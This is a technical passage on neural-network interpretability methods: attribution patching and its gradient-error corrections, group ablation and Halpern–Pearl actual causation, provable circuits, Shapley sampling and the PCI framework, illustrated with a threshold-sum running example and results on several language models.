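Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching. Let M(z) be the output score as a function of one component's activation z, and let δ be the change that a patch would make. A Taylor expansion expresses the patched score through derivatives at the current activation:

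M(z + δ) = M(z) + M′(z)δ + ½M″(z)δ² + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only M′(z)δ as its estimate of the effect. If the activation is a list of numbers, M′ is the gradient and M″ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives.

Two forward runs and one backward pass provide estimates for every component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how much computation this saves with Chinchilla 70B, a large language model with about 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. The paper suggests patching only the components with the largest estimates, so a component with a falsely low estimate may never get an exact test.

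For the smooth running example, the first derivative at a total of 7 is about 0.00000333 and the second is about −0.0000133. Removing *a* makes δ = −3.

- First-order term: 0.00000333 × (−3) ≈ −0.00001
- Second-order term: ½ × (−0.0000133) × 9 ≈ −0.00006
- Both terms together: about −0.00007
- True change: 0.881 − 0.999999 ≈ −0.119

The first-order estimate is too small by a factor of about 12,000. Adding the second-order term still leaves it too small by a factor of about 1,700.

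Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a reliability score that compares the two terms:

reliability score = |½M″(z)δ²| / |M′(z)δ|

Despite its name, a high score indicates an unreliable estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate, and Zhang and Wang suggest flagging components above about 0.1 to 0.3. The score for removing *a* is 0.00006/0.00001 = 6, so the estimate is clearly suspect. But the score greatly understates the error, because the terms of this expansion keep growing until about the twelfth. With a hard threshold, every derivative is zero and the score is 0/0, so the expansion doesn't reveal the threshold.

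### Saturated attention and cancellation

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturation in attention. An attention head compares a query from one word position with keys from others, and the softmax function converts the match scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key varies, its weight follows a sigmoid, the same curve as in the smooth running example. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, the gradient can be tiny even though a full patch would change the weight a lot.

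They found evidence of this in the language model Pythia-12B. For many of the queries and keys that attribution patching ranked much too low, patching substantially changed an attention weight. This suggests that flat regions affect gradient estimates in language models. It isn't evidence of overdetermination, however, since patching these queries and keys individually had large effects.

The second problem is cancellation. A component may affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by about 5% then reduces the estimated total to zero.

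Their improved method, AtP\*, addresses both problems. For queries and keys, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. For cancellation, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the running example, applying the first fix to the sigmoid would give the exact removal score of 0.119 for *a*.

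### Curvature further down the network

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network's later response to a patch rather than from curvature at the patched component. The same is true in the running example, where the sum is linear in input a and the nonlinearity comes one step later, so there is no curvature at a to correct.

Across three families of models, the curvature of the final score was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%.

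This comparison may exaggerate the difference. By the chain rule, the effect of the activation function's curvature on the score is multiplied by the rate at which the score changes with the neuron's output, and the local correction as they describe it omits this factor. Their results also suggest that the activation function matters. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for neurons patched before the activation function and 6.2% for those patched after it.

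Their correction adds the second-order term for the whole network. A second backward pass calculates the Hessian's effect in the direction of the patch without constructing the full Hessian. For large patches, they divide the change into several steps and recalculate the first- and second-order terms at each one.

The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true patching effects. The name task is indirect object identification. In the fact task, the model completes a factual statement.

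| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

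The correction works well on most of the name tasks, but one step makes the estimates for Pythia-410M much worse, because the patches are too large for a single expansion. On the fact tasks, even five steps leave most of the error.

Attribution patching can greatly underestimate the effect of an important component. In GPT-2 small, attention head L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) had a true patching effect of 0.765 on the name task, which ranked 7th of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged it for checking.

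### Other corrections

Several other methods modify attribution patching, but they don't all estimate the same quantity.

| Method | What it does | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Guided-AP | Uses a few exact patches to correct the other estimates | Effects of single patches |
| EAP-IG | Averages gradients while all activations change together | Scoring connections in a circuit |
| EAP-GP | Aims to reduce the effect of saturation on gradients | Finding circuits |
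| RelP | Replaces gradients with other propagation coefficients | Finding circuits |
| GIM | Changes how gradients pass through softmax and normalization | Scoring connections in a circuit |

The difference between EAP-IG and integrated gradients for one head at a time matters especially for threshold causes. Zhang and Wang point out that if only one head's activation moves along the path, the integral equals that head's exact patching effect. If all activations move together, as in EAP-IG, each score also includes interactions between components. In the running example, a scores 0.119 when it moves alone and 3/7 when all three inputs move together. For b, the scores are 0.0025 and 2/7.

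Zhang and Wang compared GIM's scores with the effects of single patches, and GIM did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. Zhang and Wang note that GIM has a different purpose. It removes a part of the softmax gradient that reflects self-repair, so its scores may differ from single-patch effects where other attention weights compensate.

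*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP. On a single prompt, attribution patching's errors have the same sign for many components. Guided-AP therefore patches a small, varied sample of components, takes the median error and adds it to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses its remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

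Errors also tend to recur across prompts. On factual completion, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79%. The same approach increased the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the name task, where the measured components were probably unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates for separate components don't guarantee an accurate account of a circuit when an experimenter changes its components together.

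### What a perfect correction recovers

For the smooth running example, the multi-step correction approaches the true effect of removing each input:

| Estimate of the fall in output | Remove a | Remove b or c |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.00001 | 0.000007 |
| One-step correction | 0.00007 | 0.00003 |
| Five-step correction | 0.069 | 0.0018 |
| Ten-step correction | 0.103 | 0.0023 |
| Exact removal | 0.119 | 0.0025 |

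A perfect correction would therefore give b and c a score of 0.0025 each, although removing both lowers the output by 0.88. With the hard threshold, it would give all three inputs a score of exactly zero. After this correction, a low score is the true effect of changing one input, not an estimation error.

The correction makes the ratios between the scores match the contributions less well. The first-order estimates are far too small, but their ratio is 3:2:2, the same as that of the contributions, because all three inputs have the same gradient. The exact score for a is about 48 times the score for b.

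A correction helps when the gradient is flat but the margin is smaller than the component's contribution. If b is absent, the total is 5, and attribution patching predicts that removing a will lower the output by 0.03, when it actually lowers it by 0.995. The gradient also underestimated the effect of L4H11, which was large under exact patching. The five components in Zhang and Wang's error measure also have large exact effects by definition, so the measure doesn't show how well any method handles components like b and c.

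The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B are more like b and c. Removing any one of them hardly changed the predictions, but removing all six changed them a great deal. Even a gradient method that perfectly predicted the effect of removing each neuron alone would score all six close to zero.

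## Testing sets of components together

Removing b from the running example barely changes the output because a and c are still there. To see b's effect, we can remove it while another input is already missing. This is how we test a candidate cause under a contingency in the Halpern–Pearl definitions. In a network, we can create the contingency and measure the result.

| Removed from the smooth example | Fall in output | Separate falls added up | Difference |
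|---|---|---|---|
| a and b, or a and c | 0.998 | 0.122 | 0.876 |
| b and c | 0.881 | 0.005 | 0.876 |
| a and the idle d | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0 |

The last column is the interaction between the two inputs, the part of the joint effect that no single removal reveals. It distinguishes b from d, which both score close to zero alone. (The three interactions are equal only because the threshold is exactly half the total.)

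### The cost of testing groups

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Testing each one separately takes 144 runs per prompt, but the heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. If their redundancy resembled the 11–0 vote, where changing the result requires removing six votes, we would have to search about 11 billion groups of six heads.

Gradients do not make it easy to test sets of components. Zhang and Wang point out that patching several components together adds a cross-term for each pair, which single-component scores omit, and that the work needed to measure these terms grows with the square of the number of components. The terms are also unreliable where the output is flat. For a and b, the cross-term at a total of 7 predicts an interaction of about 0.00008, which is about 11,000 times too small.

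Theorists have studied how hard it is in general to decide whether something is an actual cause. A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and to co-NP if every "no" answer does. For the hardest problems in either class, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Deciding whether a group is a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition requires showing that removing the group prevents the effect when certain other variables are held at their actual values, which is an NP problem, and that no smaller group would do, which is a co-NP problem. Problems that combine the two kinds form a class called DP, and *Quantifying Harm* (2022) cites Halpern's proof that deciding actual causation is among the hardest problems in that class. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) instead calls the problem NP-complete, meaning that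 it is among the hardest in NP. This is accurate for a candidate cause with only one member, since there is no smaller group to rule out.

The earlier definitions are harder to apply, because the effect has to persist under every partial return to the actual values, so even checking a proposed contingency can take a search. In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014) report that deciding causation under the 2001 definition is complete for a class one level above NP, but only NP-complete when every variable is binary. They show that the 2005 revision moved the problem to an even harder class.

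These results describe the worst case over all models, and the problem can be much easier for models with a particular structure. For fault trees, which engineers use to show how component failures combine into a system failure, *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that the problem takes only polynomial time under the modified definition but remains NP-complete under both earlier ones. Sums are also easier if we already know every contribution, though we then have little need to search. To find a smallest group whose removal turns the output off, we can remove the largest contributions first until they add up to the margin.

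*Quantifying Harm* suggests that complexity won't be a major obstacle to applying its definitions in practice, but *Searching for Actual Causes* reports that the difficulty arises even in relatively small models. Networks with thousands of components are far larger than that, so the practical methods all search only some of the groups.

### Removing a component and looking again

A greedy search removes the component with the largest effect, then tests the rest again without it. In the smooth example, the first round removes a, which leaves a total of 4. Removing b or c now lowers the output by 0.878, while d still scores 0. With 144 heads, two rounds take 287 ablations, compared with 10,296 to test every pair.

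The method depends on first-round scores that help distinguish the components. With the hard threshold, all four scores start at zero, so they give no basis for choosing a over d. If the search removes d, the next round's scores are all zero again. In an 11–0 vote, it would have to remove five voters before any remaining vote made a difference. The six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Removing the strongest one would have revealed a partner's effect, but its first-round score looked like the others'.

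The search can also find a component that contributed nothing. Suppose again that a = 3 and b = 2, and that a backup g rises from 0 to 2.5 when we remove a. The second round then finds g, because removing it lowers the total from 4.5 to 2. Freezing g at 0 while removing a avoids this mistake, but the experimenter must already suspect that g is a backup.

We can sometimes avoid removing groups of components by measuring the effect closer to each component. If we record the sum instead of the output, removing a lowers it by 3 and removing b lowers it by 2. Mueller tried this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, by studying how it continues numbered lists. Earlier work had identified a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but had not shown what fed into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the final prediction. He found that features for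 particular numbers feed into features for lists of numbers, which feed into features for increasing sequences, which feed into the feature he was measuring.

The search also returned features that respond to numbered citations, which may reflect the test texts more than counting. Mueller warns that including every such local influence would make the explanation too long to understand. His example doesn't show that the missing features were threshold causes, but the method would find a threshold cause if the experimenter knew where the sum was.

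### Circuits with guarantees

Another kind of greedy search, like the one that discarded a and kept b and c, starts with the whole network and discards components as long as the network still produces the behaviour. The remaining components form a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it has fixed values.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, study when the result of such a search is minimal. Even if removing any one component breaks a circuit, removing two together may leave it working. In their toy network, six units feed an exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The correct output is x₂. In a circuit of three of these units, the first supplies x₂, and the second and third both supply x₁, so those two cancel. Removing either the second or the third alone leaves an uncancelled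 x₁ and breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves only the first unit, which gives the correct output.

This can't happen if adding components never breaks a working circuit, a property called monotonicity. Simple greedy removal then always ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking it. The running example is monotonic as long as every input is positive. It isn't monotonic with e = −1, because b and c total 4, which turns the output on, but adding e lowers the total to 3, which turns it off.

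Hadad and colleagues also search for blocking sets, groups whose alteration breaks every circuit that leaves them out. A smallest circuit is then a smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Test every single component, then every pair, then every triple, skipping any group that contains a blocking set already found.
2. After each size, compute a smallest set that includes a member of each blocking set found so far.
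3. Check whether this set works as a circuit. If it does, stop. If not, go on to the next size.

In the running example, the pairs {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} are blocking sets, but no single input is. A smallest set that shares an input with each of these pairs has two members, such as {b, c}, and it turns the output on. So the blocking sets are the causes under Halpern's modified definition, and the possible circuits are the minimal sufficient sets of the NESS test.

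The blocking sets are more useful than the circuit for finding threshold causes. The circuit {b, c} omits a, while the blocking sets include all three inputs. They also exclude d, because the algorithm finds {a, b} first and then skips {a, b, d}. However, Hadad and colleagues stopped at groups of three, so their search would have found no blocking set in an 11–0 vote.

The guarantees in their title concern robustness. Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead used a verifier, a program that bounds what a network can output over a whole region of inputs, to prove that the circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the full network's. They tested this on small image classifiers, building 100 circuits for each dataset:

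| Images | Average size, sampled and proved | Sampled circuits that held over the whole region | Average time, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5 and 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s and 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 and 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s and 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 and 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s and 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 5.8 and 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s and 180 s |

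All the proved circuits held by construction, and they were only slightly larger. But a proof took minutes to most of an hour, while sampling took a fraction of a second, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. A proof also guarantees only that the circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour. It doesn't rule out that the discarded components were contributing too.

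### Sweeping the activations

We can scale a component's activation up or down, instead of removing it, and look for the point where the output changes. The output stays on until a falls to −0.5 or b falls to −1.5, and no value of d turns it off. This sweep measures the distance to the threshold, but for a threshold cause it has to go past zero, to values the component may never have.

Scaling all the inputs together avoids negative values. If we multiply each input by s, the total is 7s, and the output turns off when s falls to 0.5. We can stop just before that point and remove one input at a time. At s = 0.6, the total is 4.2 and the margin is only 0.7. Input a supplies 1.8, and b and c supply 1.2 each, so removing any one of them turns the output off. Removing d changes nothing. The test needs a few runs to find the threshold and one more for each component, so the number of runs doesn't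 grow with the number of pairs.

The scaled inputs lie on the path that integrated gradients follows, so this is a removal test on the steep part of that path. It has a similar weakness with small contributors. If d adds 0.2, removing it turns the output off when s is between about 0.486 and 0.5. Any positive contribution is pivotal close enough to the threshold, so the experimenter has to decide how close to scale the inputs. Scaling can also activate a backup, which would keep the total up as the other inputs fall.

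### Sampling orders and masking images

The Shapley value averages a component's effect over all the orders in which components can be restored. With many components, we can only sample these orders. For each sampled order, we start with every component ablated, restore them one at a time, and record the change at each step. Each sampled order therefore gives one measurement for every component.

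Suppose that all 144 heads contribute equally to a total with a hard threshold. In every order, exactly one head turns the output on, so each head has a value of 1/144. Testing a thousand orders takes about 144,000 runs, and each head turns the output on in about seven of those orders. That is enough to distinguish it from an idle head, but the typical error is still almost 40% of the value. The method detects overdetermined causes without a search for the right group, but it needs a great many runs.

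Most of those runs provide little information about the actual case, because a head is added last, with all the others in place, in only one out of 144 orders. In the rest, its score comes from states in which some of the other heads are missing, so the average can hide which cause was active. In the example with the backup g, the output needs b and either a or g. The Shapley value is 2/3 for b and 1/6 each for a and g, although a supplied 3 and g was 0.

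A component's responsibility score depends only on its smallest contingency, so computing it doesn't require averaging over all these states. Responsibility scores can also rank the parts of an image. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a dog on a lawn "dog" whenever it finds at least two of the head, the paws and the tail. Masking any one of them leaves the label unchanged, but masking the tail after the head changes it. Each of the three regions therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and the lawn has 0. We can split the high-scoring regions into smaller ones and repeat the test until we have a ranking of pixels, then restore pixels in that order until the label returns.

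The restored pixels are enough to produce the label, but they may include the head and paws but omit the tail, just as a circuit may omit component a. The ranking includes all three regions. Its accuracy depends on how many combinations of masks we try, because a region's score is too low if the search misses its smallest contingency.

### Suspects and witnesses

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* combines sampling with the idea behind Halpern's modified definition. That definition requires at least one set of variables that reveals the outcome's dependence on the cause when we hold them at their actual values. The framework samples many sets of variables to hold fixed and averages the results into a score called probabilistic causal impact (PCI). The variables that may change are called suspects, and those that may be held at their actual values are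 called witnesses.

Its main example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Changing only her gender doesn't help, because the bank would then check her credit and reject her. Changing only her credit doesn't help either, because the bank would still reject her without checking it. But she did not actually fail a credit check, and if we hold that fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan. No choice of what to hold fixed makes her credit matter. In a version where the bank follows its rules only some of the time, PCI scores her gender at 0.263 and her credit at 0.199. Without the witness, the scores are 0.210 and 0.240, which wrongly ranks her credit above her gender.

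To score one component, the method repeats these steps:

1. Draw a group of suspects that includes the component, and a separate group of witnesses.
2. Draw alternative values for the suspects.
3. Run the model twice with the same random noise, holding the witnesses at their actual values. In one run the suspects keep their actual values, and in the other they take the alternatives.
4. For an on-or-off outcome, count a success if the first run reproduces the actual outcome and the second reverses it.

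The score is the share of successes multiplied by the probability that a random group includes the component. In the example with the backup g, making g a witness shows the difference between a and g that the Shapley value does not.

In the running example, the result depends on how many suspects we change at once. The table gives the share of groups containing each input whose removal turns the output off, with a, b, c and d as the suspects and no witnesses:

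| Inputs removed together | a, b or c | Idle d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The method misses every cause when it tests inputs one at a time. With groups of three, it can't distinguish d from the causes, because any three inputs include at least two of a, b and c. Only pairs give the right answer, and we would have to know the margin to choose that size in advance.

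The paper recommends varying the group size and checking whether the ranking changes, which would expose the problem here. In its own tests, it corrects the scores by subtracting the score of a variable known to be irrelevant. It also proves that, under suitable conditions, keeping only the smallest successful groups recovers the modified definition exactly. That filter keeps the three pairs and removes d, but it requires some of the search that sampling was supposed to avoid, because we have to check that no smaller group would have worked.

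Witnesses can also dilute a score. By default in the paper, every remaining variable except the outcome can serve as a witness, including the sum. No removal can change the output while we hold the sum at 7. If we held it there in half the draws, the score for a in groups of two would fall from 2/3 to 1/3.

### How the framework performed

The main synthetic test has six independent variables. Two add directly to the outcome, two affect it only through whichever is larger, one counts only when a gate is open, and one has no effect. The paper tested ten predictions on two selected cases, using 20,000 draws per intervention, and all ten estimates fell on the correct side of a tolerance of about 0.151. In the pair where only the larger variable counts, the larger was more sufficient than the smaller by 0.347 when they were close and by 0.529 when they were far apart. The gated variable scored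 0.112 above the irrelevant one with the gate closed and 0.250 above it with the gate open.

This is weaker support than ten out of ten suggests. Two further predictions failed and appear in the paper only as diagnostics. One was that the gated variable's score would rise clearly when the gate opened, but it rose by 0.139 (95% interval −0.081 to 0.365), so the test didn't reliably distinguish a blocked cause from an active one. Taking the larger of two values also differs from applying a threshold to a sum, because the smaller value adds nothing to the result, while b and c each add 2 to the sum.

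A second test measured speed on many copies of the story of two people throwing stones. One thrower preempted the other in each copy, and the outcome depended on all the copies. Exact search reached its 60-minute limit at 17 variables, with 65,025 combinations to check. PCI continued to between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the settings. It identified the right thrower more than 85% of the time up to about 60 variables according to the main text, or 73 to 89 according to the appendix. Guessing would be right half the time, because each copy has only two candidates. With the same sampling budget, using witnesses raised average accuracy from 86.1% to 94.1%. By the paper's own account, the copies' independence and simple structure made the task easier.

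The closest match to a threshold cause is a simulated epidemic with two policies, a lockdown and masks. The outcome is that more than 24 of 100 people lose their susceptibility between the epidemic's peak and its end. Its probability is about 0.07 with neither policy, 0.84 with only the lockdown, 0.81 with only masks and 0.76 with both. The policies raise the probability because slowing transmission leaves more people uninfected at the peak, so more can be infected afterwards. When both policies are in place, removing either one doesn't prevent the outcome.

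PCI gave the lockdown about twice the responsibility of masks and ranked it higher in 18 of 20 simulated worlds. The ranking makes sense because, when both policies are in force, the lockdown accounts for 0.6 of the 0.7 reduction in transmission and masks for 0.1. But these contributions have a ratio of six to one, and no independent standard shows that responsibility should be divided two to one.

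The paper also compares PCI with gradients in a model where a customer's credit limit rises with age along an S-shaped curve and varies slightly with the time of day. The gradient for age is small where the curve is flat, so the gradients ranked the time of day above age over most of the range. Measuring time in minutes instead of hours divided the gradient for time by about 60. PCI ranked age first throughout because the alternative ages it tests include some beyond the flat part. Like the gradient corrections, testing these ages solves saturation but not redundancy.

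None of these tests changed components inside a language model, but a network meets the framework's main requirement, which is a causal model that someone can run. The remaining difficulty is that random sampling can take as long as checking every set of witnesses if only one set reveals a dependence.

### States the network never enters

Any method that changes several components at once can put the network into a state that no real prompt produces, and we may learn little from its response about how it normally works. Removing both b and c does this if at least one of them is present on every real prompt. Replacing a single activation with zero or an average already carries this risk, but the risk grows with the number of components replaced. In a random Shapley order, half of the components are missing on average.

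We can reduce the risk by choosing better replacements. The framework for PCI recommends drawing alternative values that the model could plausibly produce, given the actual values of earlier components. Hadad and colleagues let the components outside the circuit take any combination of values that an input in a chosen region could produce. In their tests, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by using zeros or averages as replacements still worked under all these combinations, compared with 100% of the circuits they had proved to work.

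Even then, the components inside the circuit respond to one input and those outside it to another. The proof that greedy removal ends with a minimal circuit assumes that the network could produce every such combination of activations. Nanda's two neurons violate this assumption because their activations always lie on a circle. If one input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second input gives (1, 1), which is off the circle.

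An unusual combination can still produce an ordinary result later in the network. Removing b and c lowers the sum to 3. If the sum is often 3 on other prompts, training has shaped how the network responds to that value, and the output turning off is ordinary behaviour even though the sum was lowered artificially. If the sum is never below 4 on real prompts, the same test measures a response that training may never have shaped. An experimenter who can locate the sum can check which case applies by recording its values on ordinary text.
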